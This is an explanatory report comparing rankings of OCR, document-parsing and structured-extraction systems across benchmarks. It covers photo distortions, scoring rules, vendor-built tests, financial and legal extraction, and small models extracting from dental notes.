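Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, made physical copies of all 1,355 pages in OmniDocBench version 1.5. They captured each page in five ways: on a scanner, as a phone photograph of bent or crumpled paper, as a photograph of a screen, in poor or uneven light, and at an angle. The resulting 6,775 images keep the original answer key.

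In their RankShift study, Afolabi and Lee ran 16 systems on both the digital pages and the scans and ranked them by text edit distance alone. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.95. Of the 120 pairs of systems, 12 changed order, and five of those involved the parser dots.ocr, which fell from first place to sixth. Among the other 15 systems, only 7 of 105 pairs changed order. This is somewhat reassuring for an organisation whose documents all come from a decent office scanner.

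But Afolabi and Lee tested only scanning, the mildest of the five conditions. Cui and colleagues also report results for the other four. The table gives overall scores for seven of their 20 systems. The specialised systems are mostly small models trained to parse documents, and the general ones are large vision-language models.

| System | Type | Scan | Uneven light | Photo of screen | Warped paper | Skewed photo |
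|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Specialised | 94.7 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| GLM-OCR | Specialised | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.4 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialised | 92.1 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 81.3 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Specialised | 92.1 | 89.6 | 82.5 | 86.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | Specialised | 89.6 | 76.0 | 71.7 | 66.5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | General | 89.5 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
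| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 86.2 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 87.8 | 86.9 |

DeepSeek-OCR 2 and Gemini-3 Pro are practically tied on scans, at 89.59 and 89.47. On skewed photographs, DeepSeek-OCR 2 drops to 61.28 while Gemini-3 Pro scores 89.45. Their scan scores don't predict this 28-point gap. This is the vertical pattern that Wenzel and colleagues found in image classifiers.

The ranking of all 20 systems on scans agrees less with their rankings on the other copies as the distortion gets worse. Kendall's τ is 0.78 for uneven light, 0.67 for photographs of screens, 0.60 for warped paper and 0.45 for skewed photographs. At 0.45, more than a quarter of the pairs of systems change order. The top two systems on scans, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and its predecessor 1.5, are also the top two on skewed photographs. Ranks below them change a lot, with GLM-OCR falling from third to eighth and Qwen2.5-VL-72B rising from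 14th to sixth.

Cui and colleagues belong to the Baidu team that built the PaddleOCR-VL parsers, so the same team made the benchmark and the parser that scored highest on it. A team that knows how the test images were taken can prepare its parser for those conditions, though this doesn't make the scores wrong. Cui and colleagues have published the images, so other developers can now do the same. According to *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's parser scores 95.24 on the benchmark and leads the systems it was compared with in all five conditions.

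The test images may also be easier to parse than an office's incoming mail, because Cui and colleagues retook photographs that were too blurred to read and rotated sideways or upside-down images upright.

### A test on which general models do better

Cui and colleagues concluded that small specialised parsers can handle poorly captured pages better than much larger general models. *DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had found nearly the opposite a few months earlier. It measured overall edit distance, from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst), on the original 981 pages of OmniDocBench. Edit distance was higher on photographs than on digital pages, by about 18 points on average for general models and 25 for specialised ones.

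The results of the two tests agree much more closely than their conclusions do. Six systems appear in both tests, although the versions of MonkeyOCR may differ. The table shows how much performance each system lost.

| System | Cui and colleagues: points lost from scan to skewed photo | Du and colleagues: edit distance added from digital page to photo (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | 0.2 | 3.4 |
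| dots.ocr | 2.6 | 21.2 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 14.6 | 27.0 |
| MinerU2.5 | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| MonkeyOCR | 22.5 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 23.2 | 41.0 |

The order is the same apart from a near-tie between PaddleOCR-VL and MinerU2.5. The conclusions differ mainly because Cui and colleagues also tested PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and 1.6, which came out after Du and colleagues' study. On skewed photographs, the original PaddleOCR-VL scored 77.5 and version 1.5 scored 91.7. Both are specialised parsers of the same size, so the score probably depends on whether the developers prepared the parser for photographs, not on whether it is specialised.

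The averages also depend on which general models a study includes. In Du and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score went from 14.8 to 18.2 on English pages, but two other general models, Doubao-1.6-v and Kimi-VL, each got more than 30 points worse, so a buyer can't assume that a general model will work well on photographs.

The two tests also use somewhat different photographs. Of Du and colleagues' 1,381 photographed images, 981 are digital pages with simulated damage, and the other 400 are real photographs of 100 pages under four conditions.

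Du and colleagues' results are the more worrying of the two for rankings. On English pages, 25 of the 55 pairs among their 11 systems change order between digital pages and photographs. That gives a τ of 0.09, so the ranking on digital pages barely predicts the ranking on photographs. PaddleOCR-VL drops from first to seventh, and Gemini 2.5 Pro climbs from sixth to first.

Du and colleagues undid much of this damage by running the photographs through commercial software that flattens and straightens pages, then parsing them again. PaddleOCR-VL's edit distance fell from 37.5 to 15.9, slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16.9. Excluding MinerU2.5, the share of pairs of parsers ranked in a different order than on the digital pages fell from 42% to 16%. A buyer should therefore test a parser together with the straightening software it will be used with, because the best parser for raw photographs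 may not be the best for straightened pages.

### Photographs taken by another team

*MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on Baidu's results. It covers 850 pages in 17 languages, each photographed three times, twice indoors and once outdoors. Some photographs are upside down, an orientation that Cui and colleagues had ruled out.

PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 scored 87.4 on the digital pages and 75.2 on the photographs, while Gemini-3 Pro scored 90.4 and 85.1. Cui and colleagues had ranked PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 above Gemini-3 Pro in every condition. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5's weakness in some languages, such as Hindi and Thai, explains only part of the difference, because Gemini-3 Pro was also ahead on the English pages, by 90.6 to 83.0.

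Across all 23 systems, about 20% of pairs changed order between digital pages and photographs (τ of about 0.59). The original PaddleOCR-VL scored 87.6 on digital pages and 63.6 on photographs. Version 1.5 scored almost 12 points higher on photographs but 0.2 points lower on digital pages, so a leaderboard of clean pages would not have shown the improvement.

### Pages that no parser has seen

Testing a parser on both a clean page and a photograph of it isolates the effect of the photograph, but it can't show how the parser will handle other pages. Cui and colleagues and Du and colleagues both photographed pages from OmniDocBench, whose pages and answers are public, and another test, Wild-OmniDocBench, also uses photographs of its pages. A parser tuned to these pages may score higher on every copy of them. For this reason, *P2TPO* (2026) advises treating results on Real5 and Wild-OmniDocBench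 as related evidence.

PureDocBench, the test in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, uses new pages instead. Language models wrote 1,475 documents, including invoices, contracts and medical records, as web pages, and people checked the answer keys. Each page has three versions: a clean image, an image with simulated damage, and a real photograph or compressed screenshot. The study tested 58 models released up to September 2026.

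TeleOCR, a specialised parser, ranks first on clean pages with 87.2 but eighth on the real captures with 69.1. Gemini 3.6 Flash rises from sixth to first, losing only 4.2 points. On average, general models lost 9.3 points on the real captures, compared with 14.2 for specialised parsers that first divide the page into regions and 13.0 for those that read the whole page at once. This fits Du and colleagues' finding, again with wide differences within each group.

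Simulated damage lowered scores by 3.3 points on average, compared with 11.6 for the real captures. Unreadable photographs don't fully explain the gap. Reviewers found 83 real captures that nobody could read reliably. Removing them raised scores by an average of 2.3 points, but none of the 51 models checked moved more than two places in the ranking.

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 led Cui and colleagues' test on photographs of OmniDocBench pages, but it scored only 64.5 on the clean pages from another source, ranking 44th of 58. Poor photographs can't explain that score. Tuning to OmniDocBench may be one reason, but the new pages also have different layouts, such as dashboards and very long pages, that may suit the model less.

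### How scoring rules change the ranking

Even when the pages and the parsers' outputs stay the same, the ranking depends on how the scoring program matches output to the answer key. Suppose the key treats a passage as one paragraph and a parser copies every word correctly but splits it in two. A program that pairs blocks one to one will compare the whole paragraph with half of it. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026), which introduced version 1.6 of OmniDocBench, describes a more extreme case in which a correct multi-line formula could drop from full marks to nearly zero because the parser had divided it into separate blocks. Version 1.6 tries merging and splitting a parser's blocks to find the best match.

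Afolabi and Lee measured how much such choices matter by scoring the same outputs with three matching methods and two forms of the answer key. One form lists labelled blocks, and the other gives the same content in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables. They also compared page types, layouts and three ways of measuring text similarity.

| What differs between the two rankings | Kendall's τ | 95% interval |
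|---|---|---|
| Digital pages or scans of them | 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Measure of text similarity | 0.78 on average | 0.46 to 0.97 across three comparisons |
| Form of the answer key, whole page compared at once | 0.77 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| Page layout | 0.49 on average | 0.25 to 0.69 |
| Page type | 0.48 on average | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Form of the answer key, matched block by block | 0.33 on average | −0.28 to 0.77 across four comparisons |

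Rewriting the answer key in another format therefore changed the ranking more than scanning the pages did. With block-by-block matching, nearly a third of the pairs changed order on average. GLM-OCR ranked second under one scoring procedure and 13th under another, while RolmOCR moved from 14th to fifth. Afolabi and Lee suggest that GLM-OCR adds a lot of formatting, which only one procedure penalises heavily, and that RolmOCR divides pages differently from the labelled blocks. These differences may not matter to a lender that wants a loan amount copied correctly.

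With the improved matching method in version 1.6, τ between the two forms of the answer key was still only 0.40.

The intervals are wide because there are only 16 systems, and all four intervals for block-by-block matching include zero. They show how much the result might change with a different set of systems. For these 16 systems, the choice of test pages alone does not explain the reversals. In the least stable comparison, 35.8% of pairs of systems changed order, and resampling the pages gave an interval of 30.0% to 39.2%.

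Page type affects the rankings almost as much as the form of the answer key does. dots.ocr ranked first overall but tenth on academic papers. The rankings on academic papers and on research reports were almost uncorrelated (τ = 0.07), even though both kinds of document are mostly text. These rankings come from different pages, unlike those in the scan comparison, so chance accounts for some of the disagreement, especially for small groups such as the 52 three-column pages. Still, a lender that handles one or two kinds of form has more reason to look at the scores for similar pages than at the overall ranking.

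Afolabi and Lee used text scores alone, because tables and formulas are removed from the output before text matching begins. A ranking by the overall score might move less, since text makes up only a third of it. Other teams have changed the scoring. Li and colleagues average the scores page by page, so that a few formulas can't dominate a language's result. *Granite Docling V2* (2026) describes new hand-made annotations for every OmniDocBench page and a matcher that compares a passage as a whole when the parser and the answer key divide it differently. These changes are sensible, but two scores labelled "OmniDocBench" may not be comparable as a result.

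### A tilt of two to four degrees

A much smaller change can also alter which parser ranks first. In November 2026, Reducto, which sells a document parser, compared it with seven others on 12 public benchmarks. *Introducing BenchBench* reports that the company sampled up to 500 pages from each benchmark and ran every parser on the originals and on copies tilted by 2 to 4 degrees, as often happens with faxes and copier scans.

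The median loss from tilting was only 2.2% of a parser's score, yet first place changed on 6 of the 12 benchmarks. On 9 of the 12, the winner's original lead was smaller than that median loss. Buyers therefore shouldn't give much weight to which of two nearly equal parsers ranks first.

Reducto also graded the outputs with its own judge, a language model that is given the upright page and all eight outputs without the vendors' names. Under this judge, the tilt changed first place on only 2 of the 12 benchmarks, although the median loss was larger, at 4.0%. Reducto argues that such a judge can recognise correct content in an unexpected form. One benchmark's scorer gave zero to a table whose numbers were all right, because the parser had put each standard error in the same cell as its coefficient.

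The winner may be steadier because Reducto's parser wins most comparisons under Reducto's own judge, and a parser with a wide lead keeps first place more easily. The company acknowledges its interest in the result and has published the outputs, the judge's instructions and its verdicts. When it replaced the judge's underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra picked the same winner in all 24 cases (12 benchmarks, upright and tilted), but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 15. In a separate study of 300 comparisons, the judge's choice matched people's 84% of the time when both chose a winner.

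Reducto doesn't report how often first place would change without any tilt. Suppose the two best parsers on a benchmark really differ by 0.5 points, and the gap between their scores on a single page has a standard deviation of 15 points. On 500 pages the average gap has a standard error of 15/√500, or about 0.67 points, so the better parser comes first in about 77% of samples. Whichever parser comes first has probably had some luck. Two separate samples would have different winners about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), or on roughly four benchmarks out of 12.

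This isn't an exact baseline for Reducto's result, because the upright and tilted runs used the same pages, so much of the luck in choosing them would affect both. A fairer comparison would run the parsers twice on the upright pages, since some of them may give slightly different output each time. If first place changed on one of the 12 benchmarks, the tilt would explain most of the six changes. If it changed on five, the tilt would explain very little, and the leaderboards would be even less useful for separating the top parsers than Reducto suggests.

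## Extraction benchmarks on financial, legal and medical documents

An extraction system must put the right value in the right field, which takes more than copying the text accurately. A loan file, for example, may show the amount the borrower asked for, the amount the lender approved and the balance of an older loan. The system must also return every row of a long list and leave a field empty when the file has no answer. Extraction benchmarks test these abilities directly, but their rankings depend heavily on how they count failures, and most of the benchmarks come from companies that sell extraction software.

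### Scoring a single field

The two benchmarks called ExtractBench score extracted amounts differently. The scorer that Ferguson and colleagues published at Contextual AI in February 2026 allows an error of 0.1%, so a loan of $240,000 read as $240,200 counts as correct. The one that Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues published at LlamaIndex in July requires the exact figure.

For lists, LlamaIndex's scorer first pairs the rows that a system returned with the rows in the answer key, in whatever order they come. It then computes

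Value F1 = 2C / (M + G),

where C is the number of correct values, M the number the system returned and G the number in the answer key. Suppose a fund report lists 100 holdings with three values each, and a system returns the first 60 rows perfectly and stops. Its precision, the share of returned values that are correct, is 100%. Its recall, the share of the answer key that it found, is 60%. Value F1 is 2 × 180/(180 + 300), or 75%.

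Benchmarks disagree most about how to score fields that should be blank. *Introducing AWE-Bench* (Forde, 2026) describes a test by Mantle, which sells software for managing private investments. On the test's synthetic investor documents, such as capital statements and distribution notices, models' accuracy ranges from about 16% to 94%. Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* usefully separates missing values from wrong signs and amounts that are off by a power of ten. It also reports invented values, but they don't lower the accuracy score. LlamaIndex's scorer counts an invented value as an error and gives credit for a field correctly left empty.

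These two rules can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose a form has ten fields, three of them blank. System A reads all seven filled fields correctly but invents values for the three blank ones. System B misses one filled field and leaves the blank ones empty.

| System | Filled fields right | Blank fields left empty | Accuracy, Mantle's rule | Value F1, LlamaIndex's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
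| A | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 100% | 70% |
| B | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 86% | 90% |

A lender would probably prefer B, whose only error leaves a visible gap.

### Accuracy per field and per document

Most documents can contain at least one error even when the score per field is high. If a system gets each field right with probability p, and errors in different fields are independent, the chance that all n fields of a document are right is pⁿ. The table gives the share of documents without any error.

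| Accuracy per field | 20 fields | 100 fields | 369 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 2.5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 69% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

The 369-field column matches the largest schema in Contextual AI's benchmark. To process 95% of documents with that many fields without error, a system would need to get about 99.986% of fields right.

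In practice, errors cluster within documents, so more documents are error-free than this calculation predicts. The best evidence comes from *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), LlamaIndex's harder benchmark from November, which tested 18 systems on 100 synthetic documents and reported both Value F1 and the share of documents with every value right. On one group of 12 documents averaging about 34 values each, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a Value F1 of 89.3%. If its errors were independent, only about 2% of 34-value documents would be error-free, but Astra got 8 of the 12 fully right.

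The bunching occurs because one mistake can make many values wrong. One of these documents is a broadcaster's report in which the points for each programme are capped. If a system overlooks the cap on a single row, it gets 21 of the document's 35 values wrong, because those 21 are totals that include the row. It may get all 35 right if it applies every cap.

Accuracy per field therefore can't be converted into a number of perfect documents without knowing how the errors cluster. It doesn't reliably predict which systems produce more perfect documents either. Of the 153 possible pairs among the 18 systems, 24 change order when ranked by share of perfect documents instead of Value F1. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a Value F1 of 86.8% and 34 perfect documents, while Google's Argon has a Value F1 of 61.8% and 40 perfect documents.

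Argon's low average comes largely from 30 runs that failed and scored zero. Of the 70 documents it finished, it extracted 57% without error. An organisation that can send failed documents to a clerk might prefer Argon, since a failed run is obvious, unlike a wrong value in a finished one. If nobody can process those documents, the 30 failures rule Argon out.

### Schemas with hundreds of fields

For Contextual AI's benchmark, Ferguson and colleagues collected 35 documents with 12,867 values: credit agreements, company filings, résumés, research papers and sports results. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each document and a schema listing the fields to extract, and asked for the answer in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The largest task used company filings (annual and quarterly reports to the US securities regulator) and had a schema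 of 369 fields. The benchmark drew attention because all 42 attempts at this task, seven filings by six models, gave invalid output.

This failure is weaker evidence about the model's reading ability than it seems. In 20 of the 42 attempts, the output had a stray comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON software rejects but a short program could remove. In another 19, the model returned nothing. Ferguson and colleagues didn't score the values inside the rejected outputs, so their accuracy is unknown.

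The filings account for 84% of the fields scored, which is the main reason only 4.6% of all fields passed. In the valid outputs, which came mostly from the easier documents, 72.9% of fields were correct.

Valid output can also be wrong. On the sports results, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. The 12.5% probably understates the models' accuracy, because the scorer marked down whole lists of athletes for differences in structure even when most of the values were correct.

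The ranking changed sharply with the type of document. GPT-5 came first on credit agreements, with 86.9% of fields right, and last on résumés, research papers and sports results. The two Claude models scored zero on the credit agreements because their interface didn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages, so those scores don't measure how well the models extract data from shorter contracts.

Ferguson and colleagues also tried the providers' structured output modes, which restrict a model at each step to text that fits the schema. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, although these modes should guarantee valid JSON. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, and GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell to 70.0%.

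Newer systems seldom fail in this way. In the November benchmark, 48 of 1,800 runs failed outright, 47 of them from Argon and the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. The documents were also larger, averaging over 1,400 values compared with fewer than 400 in February. The comparison isn't exact, because the February models had to produce everything in one reply. The November systems were either coding agents, which can write and run programs to inspect a file and check their own answers, or commercial extraction services that work in stages.

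Models often return correctly formatted output with errors in its contents. On Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark*, a company's leaderboard, GPT-5.4 returned valid JSON 99.3% of the time but a perfect record only 46.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on validity but returned a perfect record 42.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned valid JSON less often, at 96.6%, but perfect records more often, at 54.2%.

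Older methods have the same problem. *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (2026) tested them on extracting each company's cash holdings from its filings. It reports a strict F1 score of 4.88% for hand-written search patterns and 0% for BERT, an early language model, which couldn't match the year at the top of a column to the numbers below it.

### Long lists and dense forms

LlamaIndex's July benchmark is the broadest of these tests, with 370 documents (4,869 pages) covering 67 document types in 8 business domains. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues label task difficulty separately from how the page was captured, for example by scanning, so they can tell whether a system did badly because a list was long or because a scan was poor. The table gives the Value F1 of six of the 14 systems.

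| System | All documents | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages | Finance | Healthcare | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 92.6 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.5 as coding agent | 93.6 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 96.2 | 82.8 | 62.0 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 90.3 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 87.3 | 93.1 | 26.8 | 85.9 | 69.0 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as coding agent | 87.1 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 95.1 | 74.3 |
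| Extend Max Context | 86.3 | 92.0 | 51.3 | 79.2 | 93.3 | 56.1 |

Qwen3.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 have nearly the same overall score, at 87.3 and 87.1, but on documents of more than 50 pages they score 26.8 and 88.1. The overall scores don't reflect this gap because only 20 of the 370 documents are that long. An organisation that handles long creditor lists would therefore get a very different result from one that handles invoices.

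Most errors on long documents are omissions. LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench* reports that commercial vision-language models called directly had recall below 35% on these documents, while their precision stayed high. The models read the early rows correctly and then stopped. This is dangerous in a register or a list of adverse events because every extracted row looks right and nothing shows that others are missing. If the document includes a row count or a printed total, comparing the output with it can reveal the missing rows.

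Systems tend to make the opposite error on dense forms, which have many labelled boxes, some of them blank. They invent values for the blank boxes or copy a similar date or amount from a neighbouring box. The two coding agents differ most on these forms, where GPT-5.5 scored 95.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.4. On long lists, Claude scored slightly higher, at 93.6 to GPT-5.5's 91.7. Mortgage applications are more like dense forms than long lists.

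Some of the forms come from regulated work, including 13 filings to the Texas oil and gas regulator on which a reviewer had written corrections next to the company's own figures. The schema required both values separately. A system that merged them would lose the record of what the company originally filed.

The rankings for finance, healthcare and law also differ. Of the 91 possible pairs among the 14 systems, 27 change order between finance and healthcare, and 20 between finance and law. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 11.5 points on financial documents and trails it by about 12 on both healthcare and legal ones. But there are only 15 healthcare and 10 legal documents, compared with 145 financial ones, so chance may account for some of these reversals. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues attribute most of the differences between domains to the mix of tasks. The legal and healthcare documents include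 many long lists, such as creditors' addresses and clinical events, so a good score in law doesn't show that a system understands legal language.

The healthcare documents are also limited to payment records and logs of clinical events, which are quite different from a doctor's letter or a narrative report of a drug's side effects.

Reviewers also need to see where a value came from. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus gave the correct value and page for most fields (an F1 of 84.9%), but the exact position on the page much less often (46.4%). The coding agents scored zero on position in July because they don't return positions by default. In November, when the instructions asked for positions, GPT-6 Astra led all 18 systems with 72.2%. The two tests used different documents, so the change in scores doesn't measure progress, but the November result shows that the July zeros were due to the instructions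 rather than an inability to locate values.

### Documents whose rules change the answer

By late 2026 many systems scored above 95% on existing extraction benchmarks, so LlamaIndex built the November test to be harder. Its documents contain charts, diagrams, amendments and private definitions that change what a value means. One is a report of an investment fund's holdings followed by three amendments. According to a note, a "restatement" replaces all earlier tables. The third amendment is marked as a restatement, so the correct value for one holding is 164,865, from the last table. A system that uses the original table returns 181,170 for that holding and gets 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong.

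The copied figure is legible and matches one in the document, so a better scan or parser would not prevent this error. The same problem arises in loan files when a revised disclosure replaces an earlier one.

The best systems got these results under a limit of three hours per document. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also scored the same outputs with a limit of 30 minutes.

| System | Value F1 | Perfect documents, 3 hours | Perfect documents, 30 minutes |
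|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 as coding agent | 93.1 | 61 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra as coding agent | 96.3 | 59 | 59 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus Max Effort | 92.7 | 56 | 56 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most documents fully right, but only if the user can wait. Even then it leads by two documents in 100, and each count has a standard error of about five, so the order of the three systems could easily change on another 100 documents. Their mistakes fall on different documents, and for 84 of the 100, at least one system got everything right. A user would need some way to tell which system's answer to trust to benefit from this.

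The 61% figure is weak evidence about performance on everyday work, because the benchmark's makers deliberately kept the documents that systems found hard. They tested each design on a group of pilot systems, looked for tasks that few or none of them could complete perfectly, and made tasks harder when they proved too easy. Some of those pilot systems were also in the final test, where they may have been at a disadvantage against newcomers because the documents were partly selected for the pilot systems' particular mistakes.

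Each system ran only once on each document, and no people attempted the tasks for comparison. The models also ran at different reasoning settings: Astra at the highest, Claude Opus 5.5 at a medium one, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which got only 13 documents fully right, at the lowest. The order of the OpenAI models therefore partly reflects their reasoning settings. LlamaIndex sells LlamaExtract, so it has an interest in the results, though its best product came third.

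### Failed documents and the average

A ranking can also depend on how documents that a system fails to process are treated. *RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026), from Duke University and IBM, leaves them out. It tested six older models on extracting rules about PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, from 20 US state documents containing 46 regulations. For each regulation, the model had to return details such as the products covered, the exceptions and who must comply, along with the passage that supports each answer.

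The third column of the table gives the published average over valid outputs. The last column counts each invalid output as zero.

| Model | Valid documents, of 20 | Average over valid outputs | Average with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 16 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 20 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
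| Granite 4.0 H Micro | 20 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Counting failures as zero reverses the order of 8 of the 15 model pairs. GPT-4o drops from first to third, and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fourth to first. The more relevant column depends on whether a retry or a small repair would fix the invalid outputs. With 20 documents, one failure changes a model's average by about 0.03.

No model was best on every field. Granite 3.3 8B did best on the document's title and reference number but scored only 0.30 on the definition of PFAS, where Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.95. The models often got the document's date wrong, because it usually appears near the top without a label. They tended to choose the first date introduced by words such as "Approved on", regardless of what had been approved. Such wording looks like a spurious cue of the kind that Štefánik and colleagues measured in question answering.

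Some of the lost points come from the scorer, which counts "rug" and "rugs" as different products and accepts only one reference when a law has both a bill number and an act number. Poor supporting passages are a more serious weakness. Granite 4.0 H Micro scored 0.62 for its values but only 0.16 for its passages, so a reviewer would have to search the document to check many of its correct answers.

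Long documents produce the same problem on a larger scale. micro1's *LongExtractionBench* tested seven systems on 225 documents with an average of 358 pages. Claude Opus 4.8 had a recall of 70.7% on the 116 documents it finished, and GPT-5.5 had 52.7% on the 198 it finished. If unfinished documents count as zero, recall is about 36% for Claude and 46% for GPT-5.5. Claude's lead came from being scored on an easier set, since GPT-5.5 was ahead by 77.8% to 73.2% on the 61 documents that all seven systems finished.

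### The same products in competing benchmarks

Several extraction products appear in more than one benchmark, so their rankings can be compared across tests. But the companies that sell them built or paid for most of the tests. Reducto commissioned LongExtractionBench, and *LongArray-Extract* (Reyhan, Bajor and Hao, 2026) reports a test by Extend on 45 documents with long lists. Extend's product scored 99.2%, and its closest rival, which Extend identifies as Reducto Deep Extract, scored 97.4%.

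| Benchmark | Built or paid for by | Order of the companies' products |
|---|---|---|
| LongArray-Extract | Extend | Extend, Reducto |
| LongExtractionBench | Reducto | Reducto, Extend, LlamaIndex, Datalab |
| ExtractBench, July | LlamaIndex | LlamaIndex, Reducto, Extend, Datalab |
| ExtractBench Pro, November | LlamaIndex | LlamaIndex, Datalab, Extend, Reducto |

In every row, the company behind the test also makes the highest-scoring product listed. This can happen without cheating, because a company that knows which documents its customers struggle with will improve its product on them and also put them in its benchmark. micro1 chose the documents for Reducto's test and had people check the answer key, but Reducto designed much of the method.

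Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different versions of LlamaExtract. Reducto's LongExtractionBench tested the Agentic version, whereas LlamaIndex's July benchmark introduced the more accurate Agentic Plus. In the July benchmark, the older Agentic version scored 89.5 overall, just behind Reducto's 90.4, and 78.6 to Reducto's 92.0 on documents of more than 50 pages. So Reducto beat that version on long documents in both tests. The results still conflict for Extend, which beat LlamaExtract Agentic in Reducto's test but scored only 51.3 on long documents in LlamaIndex's.

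The change between July and November is harder to explain by version differences. Reducto Deep Extract's Value F1 fell from 90.4 to 58.4, and it got only one of the 100 November documents fully right. Datalab's rose from 64.5 to 82.5, although LlamaIndex had switched to a different Datalab configuration. Reducto's result suggests that a product can be very good at returning every row of a long list, which the July test rewards, and poor at applying a document's own rules, which the November test rewards.

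The software around a model can change how it ranks. In the July test, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 worked as coding agents, Claude led by 88.1 to 78.9 on documents of more than 50 pages. When micro1 sent long documents directly to the same models, GPT-5.5 led. Claude's limit on the length of a single reply cut off 67 of its answers, while a coding agent can build a long answer piece by piece in a file. The documents also differed, so the software may not explain the whole reversal. But buyers can't use a leaderboard that ranks models alone to predict which model will do better inside a particular product.

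## Studies that compare model rankings on general and specialised tests

The most direct way to test whether general benchmark rankings predict specialised ones is to rank the same models on both kinds of test and measure how closely the rankings agree. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, with dental notes, drug labels, industrial maintenance and a few other subjects. Each comparison covers six to twenty models, so the correlations have wide margins of error.

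### Small models on dental notes

*Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (Chuang, Mody and colleagues, May 2026) is the study closest to the situation of a buyer with confidential documents. The researchers wanted to extract information from dentists' progress notes, which are free text full of abbreviations. The notes contain patients' health information and had to stay inside the institution, so the researchers considered only open models small enough to run on local computers.

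The researchers drew 1,200 notes at random, and dentists marked 19 types of information in them, such as medications, the stage of gum disease and how often the patient brushes. They used 200 notes for development and kept the other 1,000, with 6,013 marked items, for the final test. Each model wrote and revised its own prompts for each type of information, tried them on part of the 200 notes and kept the best ones. In the final test, the model first classified whether a sentence contained that type of information, then extracted the information.

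The researchers picked 12 candidate models by their scores on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Two of the 12 never finished writing prompts. The researchers stopped one after more than two days and the other after more than four, when both had scores near zero. Eight of the other ten had scores on a public leaderboard. The table shows how well three rankings agreed with the final test.

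| Ranking compared with the final test | Models | Kendall's τ, F1 | Kendall's τ, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 8 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| IFEval | 8 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Each model's own score on the development notes | 10 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

When models were ranked by F1 on the dental notes, 5 of the 28 pairs (18%) were in a different order than on MMLU, and 6 were in a different order than on IFEval. Only the MMLU result is statistically significant at the 5% level, but a difference of one pair is no reason to trust MMLU more than IFEval. Spearman's ρ between MMLU and the notes is 0.79, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.96, so MMLU could be anything from a nearly useless guide to performance on the notes to an excellent one.

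Neither benchmark predicted recall well. About a third of the model pairs changed order when ranked by recall instead of benchmark score, and the agreement between the rankings could be due to chance. This matters for regulated extraction because a model with low recall misses information it should extract.

The models' own scores on the development notes predicted the final ranking better. That comparison includes two more models, but on the same eight, the scores that Chuang and colleagues published imply that only 2 of the 28 pairs changed order. They call this a label-free way to choose a model because it doesn't use the 1,000 test notes, but it does use the labels that four dentists gave the 200 development notes. Those notes come from the same institution as the test notes and cover the same 19 types of information, so they should predict the result better than a general exam does.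 The more useful finding is that 200 notes were enough to predict the ranking this closely.

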